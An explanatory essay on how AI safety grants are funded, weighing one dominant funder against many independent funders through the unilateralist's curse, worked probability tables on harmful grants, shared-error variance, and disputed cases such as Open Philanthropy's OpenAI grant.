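# One dominant funder or many independent funders in AI safety: harmful grants, shared mistakes and how to balance them

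## How AI safety work is paid for, and the two ways funding can go wrong

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether people misuse the systems or lose control of them. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and a small number of people decide where that money goes. These people may work for one very large funder, many small ones or a mixture, and the arrangement affects which mistakes they make. When there are many funders, a harmful project can get money even if only one of them approves of it. A good project may get none if one funder dominates and misjudges it.

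### What the grants buy

The biggest grants create or expand whole organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post from the field's largest funder, lists $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years.

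Small grants mostly pay for a person's time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was roughly $42,000. The announcement argues for grants of this size on the grounds that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes even smaller rapid grants of up to $20,000 for things like events and travel, and decides on them in five days on average, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

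Some of the money goes into politics and public argument. The priorities of one large donor, Jaan Tallinn, include AI liability laws, off-switches and limits on the speed of AI development.

### Donors, foundations, advisers and regrantors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are donors who give their money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving is an advisory body whose staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" but stayed a separate organisation because it wanted to advise other donors later on.

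A regrantor is someone who gets a budget from a donor and uses their own judgment to decide how to spend it. Manifund runs a regranting programme and publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons.

A funder, in the strict sense, is a person or organization that can decide alone to pay for a project. A regrantor with a modest budget is a funder, but Longview Philanthropy, an advisory organization, is one only some of the time. When Longview recommends a grant to a client, the client still has to approve it, but Longview can also pay from its own funds, according to its description of its granting process. Individuals can hold both roles. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview and also has a regranting budget at Manifund. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* explains that this budget lets him back projects that Longview may not want to endorse publicly, or that fall below the roughly $200,000 at which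 Longview usually becomes interested.

The names that come up most often are these:

- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises many donors but gets most of its money from Good Ventures; of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, other donors supplied a little over $200 million, as Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported.
- Longview Philanthropy, which dates from 2018, advises people who give more than $1 million a year and runs pooled funds, among them the Frontier AI Fund, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.
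- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds in which part-time judges recommend grants to a donor. Twelve judges did so for Tallinn in 2025, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records, and Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026.
- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation names "AI resilience", meaning society's readiness for AI's dangers, as one of its programmes, though by November 2026 it had published neither a list of those grants nor a way to apply.
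- Manifund, founded in 2023, is an open website where people post proposals and donors or regrantors pay for them.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small, early grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026; the Transformative AI Fund, with new staff, has taken over most of its territory.

Manifund profiles another seven funders, several of them new. Some donors and grant evaluators are involved with more than one funder, so the funders are less separate than a list suggests.

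### Four outcomes, and why harm is different from waste

A project can be good or harmful, and a funder can pay for it or refuse. That gives four outcomes.

| | The funder pays | The funder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | The work goes ahead | False rejection: the work waits for another funder, or never happens |
| Harmful project | False acceptance: the world ends up worse off | No harm, so long as every other funder refuses too |

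Both entries on the right depend on what other funders do. Another funder can correct a false rejection by funding the project, but other funders can't undo a false acceptance by declining to fund it.

Funding a project that achieves nothing, good or bad, is also a false acceptance, but a much milder one. Funders of early-stage work expect it to happen often. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* tells donors that most of the fund's grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional great success has to make up for the rest. This reasoning holds as long as the worst a grant can do is achieve nothing. Suppose a fund makes twenty grants of $50,000. If nineteen achieve nothing and one starts an important laboratory, the donors have done well, because the most any grant could lose was $50,000. But if one of the nineteen instead sped up the arrival of a dangerous technology,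 the loss would not be limited to the size of the grant, and it would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

A well-meant safety project can do harm in several ways. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), an essay on a scheme for paying projects retroactively, lists five: drawing attention to hazardous information, running a harmful outreach campaign, performing dangerous experiments, bringing advanced AI closer, and intensifying competition between AI laboratories.

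A small group might ask for money to publicise an obscure way in which AI could help somebody do great damage, so that defenders can prepare. Defenders may well read the report, but so may people who had never thought of the attack, and whether the grant does good depends on which readers make more use of it. Similarly, a researcher might propose to publish an analysis of the most promising routes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Safety researchers would learn what to prepare for, but an AI laboratory could use the analysis as a plan of work, which would leave everyone less time to prepare.

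Neither grant is plainly harmful, and thoughtful people could disagree about both. Funders face real cases like these. According to Manifund, the organisers of the 2026 SFF round asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed. The round recommended 115 grants in total. A dispute doesn't show that a project is harmful, but the number of disputes suggests that the question of harm isn't limited to a few unusual proposals.

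### Ninety-nine refusals and one cheque

Suppose there are 100 funders who do not coordinate, and any one of them could pay for an outreach campaign alone. Ninety-nine study it, conclude that it would do more harm than good, and decline. The hundredth disagrees and pays, so the campaign goes ahead just as it would have if all 100 had approved.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful action alone, somebody takes it too often. This happens even if no actor is selfish or generally optimistic, because each misjudges the action's value somewhat, some too high and some too low. Averaging their estimates would cancel many of these errors, but the actor with the highest estimate is the one who goes ahead. The highest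 of many estimates tends to be above the true value, and further above it as more actors are added.

One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### One blind spot and no second opinion

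Suppose a single funder supplies nine-tenths of the money, and its staff wrongly believe that a certain line of mathematical research on AI will never produce useful results. Ten teams apply to do the research and the funder turns them all down. All ten refusals come from the same misjudgment. This is a shared error, and it does not average out however many teams apply. Ten independent funders would have made separate judgments, and some of the teams would probably have got grants. With one dominant funder, the remaining tenth of the money might keep one or two teams going while the others find different jobs. Because hardly anyone is then doing the research, hardly any results appear that could show the funder its mistake.

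A dominant funder is one so large that most grantees could not replace its money if it left. Such a funder can leave work unfunded without having decided against it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient grantmaker gave several reasons why organisations that Coefficient thinks well of can still be short of money. The organisation may want money from other funders, which is scarcer. Its extra plans may be good but not good enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Or its request may be waiting because nobody has time to review it, which leaves the organisation about as badly off as if staff had reviewed the request and refused it.

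Legal and reputational limits can also narrow what a funder considers. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), an outgoing manager described gradually adapting what they would consider to the practical limits of the charity that housed the fund. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy took disproportionate time and carried legal risk. The LTFF was small, so other funders could fund some of what it passed over. If a dominant funder limited itself in the same way, such grants would be hard to get anywhere.

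### Why the cure for one danger feeds the other

The natural response to a dominant funder is to set up more independent ones. Some organisations already try to fill the gaps it leaves. Longview, for example, recommends projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully or that would benefit from a wider mix of donors, according to *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*. But each new funder who can act alone adds to the chance that someone will overrate a harmful project and fund it. The natural way to reduce this risk, known as the unilateralist's curse, is to make funders agree before anyone pays. That brings back the trouble with having one funder, because people proposing a project that few understand now have to persuade several funders.

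It is hard to avoid both funding harmful projects and rejecting good ones just by counting funders' votes. For example, three funders might consider two proposals that each get one yes. One is an excellent idea that only one funder understood, and the other is a harmful idea that only one funder overrated. A rule requiring one yes would fund both, and a rule requiring two would fund neither. Any rule based only on the number of votes must treat the two proposals the same. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the projects, or of which funders tend to be right about which kinds of project.

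A similar problem came up in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A commenter who sometimes judges grants for the SFF named five organisations, including the AI-testing groups METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million well. The commenter argued that if part-time judges can choose well after a month or two of looking, Coefficient ought to be able to do so too, and if they can't, the SFF is doing net harm and should stop. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that Coefficient was glad to support many of the SFF's grantees and in some cases simply hadn't got round to giving more, but that they knew specific things that counted against certain others. So some SFF grants may fill gaps that Coefficient left, while others may be bad grants that Coefficient was right not to make, and an outsider who sees only that one funder paid and the other didn't can't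 tell which are which.

Giving every funder a veto over grants that others want to make does not solve the problem either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can block an action, the same curse applies in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides and good projects are blocked too often.

People also disagree about which danger is worse. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations avoid acting, or blocking action, on their own judgment alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, defends lone action and emphasizes that the three philosophers themselves concede that history does not support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule of restraint, but it carries less weight for grants whose worst outcome would be irreversible, because a long run of beneficial lone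 actions is little evidence about a rare and very large loss.

### What a designer of funding has to decide

The decisions come in an order, because the later ones rest on the earlier estimates.

1. How likely is it that funders acting separately will back a harmful project? The answer depends on how many of them there are and how far their judgments stray from the truth.
2. What do the dominant funder's mistakes cost, in good work that goes without money and in errors that nobody corrects?
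3. How many funders are really independent? Two funders who rely on the same adviser may amount to little more than one.
4. How many funders should there be, and how many of them must say yes before a project gets its money? The second number is the approval rule.
5. Where several judges share one pool of money, how much of it should follow each judge's opinion?
6. Which grants are risky enough to need a second approval, and should anybody hold a veto over them?
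7. When new money arrives, how much should go to the largest funder and how much to everyone else?

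## Estimating how often many funders will back a harmful project

The unilateralist's curse worsens as funders are added, at a rate that depends on how harmful the project is and how far off funders' estimates tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues include these quantities in a model that anyone can work through with a table of the normal distribution.

### From one funder's error to the group's

A project has a true value V, which nobody knows. V is positive if the project does more good than harm. Each of N funders makes an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent and average zero, so no funder systematically overestimates or underestimates V. Every funder wants what is best for the world and funds the project whenever its own estimate is above zero.

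Now suppose V is negative. A funder approves the project only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate over zero, which takes an error larger than −V. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance of a wrong approval is

p = 1 − F(−V).

The funder refuses with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N funders refuse is (1 − p)^N. One yes is enough, so the chance that the project gets its money is

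P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a funder approves only when it overestimates the project's value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Two funders both refuse with probability 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71, so P is 0.29. P rises to 0.50 with four funders, 0.58 with five and 0.82 with ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four funders, but the exact figure for four is 0.499, so it first passes 50% at five.

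Only the ratio of V to the typical error matters, so the same formula covers milder and worse projects:

| True value, in standard deviations of the error | 1 funder | 2 funders | 4 funders | 5 funders | 10 funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

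Better judgment greatly reduces the chance that a harmful project gets funded. If ten funders halved their errors, a project at −1 would move to the −2 row, and its chance of getting money would fall from 0.82 to 0.21. That is not much higher than the chance with one funder and the original errors.

To use the table, you have to guess the size of the errors. One way is to have several people score the same proposals independently and measure how much their scores vary. This variation doesn't include any mistake they all make, so it gives a lower limit on the size of the errors. V can't be measured in advance, so trying several rows is more honest than picking one.

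The number of harmful proposals matters as well. If ten proposals a year are worth −1, one funder would back one or two of them, five funders would back about six between them, and ten funders about eight. But extra funders also make good projects more likely to be funded. A single funder wrongly refuses a project worth +1 about 16% of the time, but two funders both refuse it only 2.5% of the time.

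### The winner's curse, and a higher bar

Auction theorists call the same pattern the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth the same to each of them. Each estimates the field's value, and the company with the highest estimate wins. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. So the winner tends to overpay, even though the estimates are correct on average.

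When five funders assess a harmful project worth −1, the most favourable of their estimates averages about +0.16, so the project looks slightly good to the funder who ends up paying for it. An overconfident bidder in an auction makes the same mistake but loses only its own money, whereas a funder who backs a harmful project also harms other people.

Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate (bid shading). They ask what the field would be worth if their bid turned out to be the highest. A funder can do the same, without speaking to anyone, by asking what the project would be worth if every other funder had refused it. Its decision matters only in that case, because the project goes ahead anyway if another funder pays for it.

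Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the bar should be in one example. The projects' true values and the funders' errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The true values are centred on zero, so good and harmful projects are equally common. A lone funder should back any project it estimates to be worth more than zero. Two funders should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

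Errors in this example are as large as the real differences between projects, so on average half of any estimate is error. A funder whose estimate is 0.54 should therefore expect a true value of 0.27. If it then supposes that the other funder has considered the project and refused, the expected value falls by 0.27, to zero, so 0.54 is the point at which funding stops being worthwhile. With four funders, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and supposing three refusals lowers it to zero. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier working-paper version, gives the general rule. Each possible bar has a total, found by multiplying every possible project value V by the chance that at least one funder's estimate clears the bar, weighting the results by how common each V is, and adding them up. The best bar is the one with the highest total.

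If four funders all raise their bar for funding from zero to 1, a project worth −1 gets funded 9% of the time instead of 50%. A project worth +1 still gets funded 94% of the time, down from almost always. The higher bar mainly hurts modestly good projects. The chance of funding for one worth +0.5 drops from 99% to 77%.

These gains depend on every funder raising its bar. If one of the four raises its bar to 1 and the others leave theirs at zero, the harmful project still gets money 42% of the time. The careful funder has reason to be stricter when the others have low bars, because a refusal from a funder with a low bar is stronger evidence that the project is harmful. If there is only one other funder and it is careless, the careful funder's best bar is about 0.84 instead of 0.54.

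The calculation also requires each funder to know how many others there are, how good projects usually are and how large the errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, and they suggest alternatives such as voting or letting one party decide for all. A grantmaker can still use a cruder version of the test. They can count the funders who could have paid for the project but haven't, assume that all of them considered it and said no, and ask whether the grant still looks worthwhile.

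### When AI safety funders are really in this situation

The formula overstates the danger if its assumptions don't hold, and for many grants they don't. A funder can check them with five questions.

1. Can one funder pay for the whole project? Dozens of people and bodies could cover a grant of $42,000, the Long-Term Future Fund's average. Hardly anyone except Coefficient Giving could supply the $160 million that went to Resolution.
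2. Is the harm hard to undo? Nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea once people have read it, but a badly run fellowship can close. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse survives in a milder form when harm is reversible, because undoing a mistake costs money and the damage may come before anyone notices.
3. How many funders see the proposal? N in the formula is the number who would read it and could pay. If a researcher approaches one adviser privately, N is one, however many funders exist.
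4. Can an applicant take a refused proposal to the next funder? *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay in favour of more large funders, counts this as a benefit, since one grantmaker can step in where another won't. The same open door serves harmful projects.
5. Do the funders judge separately, without learning what the others thought?

A 2023 experiment by the organisation Nonlinear met most of these conditions. Applicants submitted one proposal that a network of more than 50 funders could read. Kat Woods of Nonlinear encouraged people whom one funder had turned down to keep asking, because evaluation is noisy and a project needs only a few funders to say yes. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* collects the argument that followed. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that evaluation is noisy but warned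 that the same persistence leads to the unilateralist's curse.

If 50 funders had each judged every proposal independently, even a project at −2 would have had a 68% chance of being funded. If only five of them had judged it, the chance would have been 11%. Woods expected the network to lower the risk, partly because these donors were already giving on their own and partly because Nonlinear planned channels where they could discuss applicants. A funder could then see that others thought a project was harmful, which is usually hard to find out.

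It is doubtful that funders would use such channels. Participants in the same discussion gave several reasons why grantmakers keep negative opinions to themselves. Their doubts are often about the applicant rather than the idea, and the applicant may hear of them. A grantmaker gains nothing by speaking and may make an enemy. Busy grantmakers also stop reading once a proposal is clearly below the bar, and by then may have no firm view on whether the project is useless or harmful. The next funder may therefore learn very little even from an honest report of a refusal.

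### What changes when a condition fails

Suppose the project costs more than any one funder will give. With five funders, V = −1 and the same errors as before, the chance of at least one yes is 0.58. If the project needs two funders, the chance that it gets enough is 0.18, and if it needs three, 0.03. With ten funders, the three chances are 0.82, 0.49 and 0.20. A large budget therefore gives some protection against a harmful project, without anyone having to design it. This protection disappears if the project can do its harm with part of the budget. Half the money for an outreach campaign, for example, may pay for a smaller campaign that could still spread a hazardous idea.

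Applicants who give up early also reduce N. If they stop after two funders, N is two and P is 0.29, even in a field with ten funders. A common application form reduces paperwork, but it also removes this protection.

If some of the harm can be reversed, the expected loss falls, but by a smaller proportion than the harm does. Suppose somebody could undo half the damage, so that V is −0.5 instead of −1. A milder harm is easier to mistake for a benefit, so the probability P that at least one of the five funders backs the project rises from 0.58 to 0.84. The expected loss, P multiplied by the size of the harm, falls from 0.58 to 0.42, or by about 27%.

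Pooling what funders know makes the biggest difference. If five funders average their estimates and act on the average, the project at −1 gets funded about 1% of the time instead of 58%. That figure assumes their errors are independent. Funders who have read the same essays and consulted the same experts would gain much less by averaging.

### Does history favour the lone actor?

Bostrom and colleagues base their concession about history on the mavericks who started much of what people now call progress while most of their contemporaries opposed them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them.

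They offer two replies. People may remember the lone actions that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Strong pressures against acting alone may also have held earlier societies back too far, in which case the curse was real but did good by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence. They add that scientists now win prizes for originality, so the old pressure may have weakened, and the benefit of the curse with it.

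In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein argues that the pressure to conform remains. People still stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters, sometimes just by withholding funding. He adds that finding a better way of doing things is hard to begin with. He lists people who did great good against the prevailing view, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told colleagues to wash their hands. He accepts that caution is right for weapons technology and the like, but says the dangers there are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the problem. He thinks anyone who wants to stop a project should argue that it does harm rather than appeal to a general rule.

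Part of this disagreement is about the average true value of projects. The bars of 0.54 and 1 assume that good and harmful projects are equally common. If true values averaged +1 instead of zero, the best bar for two funders would be about −0.1, so funders who ignored the curse and funded whatever looked good would be acting almost exactly right. The curse would still exist, since the best bar for a single funder would be lower, at −1, which means accepting even proposals that look mildly bad. Hornbein's examples are evidence that lone actors tend to have good ideas, but they are weak evidence about proposals to AI safety funders, which come from a different mix of people and carry different risks.

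Some commenters on Hornbein's essay argued that technology increasingly allows a single action to have irreversible effects everywhere, though another replied that people in every age could have said this. Commenters also objected that the model assumes people want the same outcome and differ only in their estimates of it, whereas Ellsberg and the officials around him may have disagreed about what was good. If so, a majority vote among those officials would have reflected what they wanted and been little evidence of whether the leak would help the world. AI safety funders share more of their aims than the people in most of the historical cases, so when only one of them backs a project, that decision is more likely to be an error.

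Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the paper's argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist whose software flags a promising malaria drug for possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch them. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are wrong about their own ideas, but a market does well when many of them try. Armstrong expects the curse to do real damage where society has no such protection: in rare and extreme risks, in badly regulated areas and in new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories.

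His argument suggests also asking whether any later check would catch a mistake in a grant. Proposed laboratory research may face a publication review, for example, while a proposal to publicise a danger next month would probably face no further check.

Armstrong also notes that the table can understate how often very harmful projects get funded. In the table they rarely get money, because hardly anyone misjudges them badly enough. But there is little data on extreme risks, so people rely on their own theories and reach very different conclusions, and their errors grow with the stakes. If evaluators typically misjudge a project at −10 by 10, it has the same 58% chance of funding with five funders as a project at −1 that they misjudge by 1, and it does ten times the damage.

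### Grants that people later called harmful

All of the probabilities so far come from assumptions. Evidence from actual grants could replace some of these assumptions, but there is very little of it, and most of it is opinion.

Zabel wrote that, in her experience, a substantial fraction of the "longtermist" applications that funders reject seem harmful in expectation. Longtermist applications are those aimed at the far future, including AI safety. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, similarly said that many of the proposals current funders pass over were, in those funders' view, either harmful or of little value. Both evaluated applications professionally, so their judgments are some evidence, but they are untested forecasts by the people who rejected the applications. Woods doubted that a majority of 100 well-informed people would often agree that a given project was harmful. Another participant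 reconciled the two positions by pointing out that an evaluator can be fairly sure that a quarter of a group of proposals is harmful without being sure about any one of them.

Follow-up studies could test such forecasts if they looked for harm. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched public sources for the results of 23 grants worth about $800,000. He rated 11 as successful as expected or better, three as disappointing and three as unsuccessful. He found too little to judge the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money. The lowest rating on his scale was "not successful", so harmful grants were not separated from those that achieved nothing. Harm would also be hard to find with this kind of search, because public sources don't connect the damage from a hazardous idea or a faster race between laboratories to the grantee.

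The best-known disputed grant is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group with other sources of income. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also promised yearly informal reviews and a more thorough one before any renewal, which would assess whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched for the thorough review and did not find it.

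Informed people disagree about whether this grant did good or harm. In the discussion of *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), Ryan Greenblatt called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat bought influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Nick Laing replied that the grant could be strongly harmful if it had sped up the race to build dangerous AI by even a thousandth of a percent. Greenblatt said he would gladly accept that much acceleration if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true acceleration was far larger. He attributed most of it to safety-minded people going to work there, most of whom would have gone without the grant. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the question highly debatable.

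This case doesn't fit the curse well. The grant came from the field's largest funder, not from a fringe donor whom everyone else had overruled, and OpenAI could have continued without it. Cases like this led some participants in the 2023 funding debate to complain that people use talk of harmful projects to keep money in the hands of Open Philanthropy and its allies, whose own record includes support for the laboratories building advanced AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, went further in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 podcast episode. He judged the overall effect of Open Philanthropy's actions to be bad, though he was much less confident once he set aside the constraints that its main donor imposed. His view concerns a whole portfolio, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of harmful grants either.

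People who leave a grantee can also cause harm. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, which Coefficient supports, and left in 2025 to lead Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the angry reaction. Coefficient did not drop Epoch over the departure, and Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Someone who thinks Mechanize is dangerous might count part of its effect as a harm of the earlier grants to Epoch, but funders could not easily have predicted it when they assessed those grants, and more votes on the proposals would probably not have helped.

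The most informative cases would be proposals that one funder refused as harmful and another then funded. A funder could list its refusals of this kind, write down in advance what harm it expected, and check a few years later whether that harm occurred. Even twenty or thirty cases would show whether a funder that approves a project alone has usually seen something the others missed or made a mistake. Without such cases, anyone using the formula has to guess the share of harmful proposals and the size of funders' errors.

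## Estimating what a dominant funder's mistakes cost

The simplest way to stop the most optimistic funder from deciding is to let only one funder decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule. Of the people able to take an action, the tallest takes it if they think it will do good, and the others refrain regardless of their own views.

Under this rule, the chance of backing a bad project doesn't depend on the number of funders. Five funders acting separately would back a project worth −1 about 58% of the time, but the tallest of them would back it only 16% of the time, the same as any lone funder. The funders don't have to communicate or work out a higher bar. In the philosophers' calculations for five people, the rule does nearly as well as the best common bar.

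Letting only the tallest funder decide also blocks some good projects. A project worth +1 would almost certainly find a backer among five separate funders, but the tallest alone would refuse it 16% of the time. The rule stops the group from acting too often, but it makes every decision depend on one person's judgment, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that it gives no protection against that person's biases.

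Having a dominant funder works much like this rule, with wealth in place of height. If a project costs more than the other funders can pay, it goes ahead only if the dominant funder likes it. The rule doesn't hold for small projects, because many other people can pay for them. So a field with a dominant funder can suffer from the unilateralist's curse in its small grants and from unchecked errors in its large ones. Because the same funder decides year after year, a bias that would spoil one decision can affect hundreds of grants.

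### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose a funder makes M grants and misjudges each one somewhat. Part of the error is the same for every grant, such as a wrong belief about when advanced AI will arrive. The rest is specific to each grant, such as a mistaken impression of the applicant. Let the variance of the error on a single grant be 1, and let r be the fraction of that variance that comes from the common part.

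Averaging over the grants does nothing to the common part, which keeps its variance of r. The individual parts partly cancel, so their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/M. Adding the two gives

variance of the average error = r + (1 − r)/M.

With 100 grants and no shared error, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Making more grants barely helps after that:

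| Shared part of the variance (r) | 1 grant | 10 grants | 100 grants | 1,000 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Suppose the funder typically misjudges the value of each of 100 grants by $1 million. If its errors are independent, it will typically misjudge the total by about $10 million. If half the variance in its errors is shared across the grants, that rises to about $71 million. Five funders with unrelated blind spots, each making 20 of the grants, would reduce it to about $32 million.

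A larger spread of outcomes isn't always a loss. In the earlier example of ten teams pursuing one line of research, suppose the research is good and any funder has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing it. If one funder judges all ten teams, all get money or none do. If ten independent funders judge one team each, about seven teams get money. The expected number of wrongly refused teams is three either way. But with a single funder, nobody works on the line 30% of the time, compared with about six times in a million with ten funders.

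The harm from shared error therefore depends on how much more the first team adds than the tenth. If every team adds the same amount, a single funder does as well on average as ten, but its results vary more. In research that hardly anyone has tried, one or two teams are often enough to discover whether the line is any good, so losing all ten is far worse than losing three.

A funder can roughly estimate r from its own forecasts if someone who doesn't share its views judges the results. Suppose it predicts a score for each of 100 grants and typically misses by 10 points. If the overestimates and underestimates cancel to an average miss of about 1 point, the errors are mostly independent. An average miss of 7 points would suggest that about half the variance is shared. This method leaves out false rejections, because the proposals a funder refuses usually produce no results to compare with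 its forecasts.

### How one mistake spreads

The most direct loss is good work that goes unfunded. Coefficient has given a rough indication of its size by telling outside donors that it can typically recommend AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the weakest ones that Good Ventures funds. If so, each $1 million that Good Ventures spends on its weakest grants instead of on such projects forgoes as much value as another $1 million to $4 million of those grants would produce. This is Coefficient's own estimate, given to people it hopes will donate. It also leaves out good projects that Coefficient's staff underrate.

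Grantees may also change their plans before the funder sees them. Jack Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He runs a business advising large donors and a fund of his own, so he has an interest in persuading donors to use other funders, but one would expect people to behave this way when their salaries depend on one decision. This behaviour also hides the harm, because if ten organisations drop an unusual project in expectation of a refusal, the funder has no record that anyone wanted to do the work.

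Smaller funders can copy a mistake too. A fund with two staff may reasonably assume that a large funder with many specialists had a good reason to reject a project. If every small fund reasons this way, one misjudgment leads to a dozen refusals that look independent. The earlier advice to imagine that every other funder has refused a project makes this worse when most of those funders are only following the largest.

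The large funder may not have judged the project to be bad. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team recommended Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that a refusal reveals nothing about the reason for it, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. His colleagues often declined work they thought good or important because another organisation was better placed to fund it, or because they had other priorities that quarter. If the large funder gave a short reason with each refusal, such as "no capacity" or "possible harm", the next funder would know whether it had cause for concern.

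A funder can also choose every project well and still fail all its grantees at once by losing its money or its reputation.

### What happened when Good Ventures narrowed its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and did not expect to enter new ones in the near term. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave research on digital minds as an example of what Good Ventures would not fund. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this research, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. People who followed the field said the other losses included work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

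Moskovitz explained that each unusual area used up attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and that he and Tuna had to defend it in public. Money was not the scarcest of these resources. He worried that work on digital minds would encourage people to think that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the Terminator films, and said he hoped other donors would pay for it. Because the couple provided so much of the field's money, their judgment about what they could support determined what the whole field could easily do.

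The cuts also affected organisations closer to AI safety. According to a comment in the November 2024 thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Lightcone had lost its support. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a website where researchers publish and debate much of the field's work.

In October 2025, about fifteen months after the announcement, Berger reported a partial reversal: Good Ventures would again consider grants for digital minds, a wider range of AI policy work on the political right, and a few smaller areas. He did not think the reversal changed much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors.

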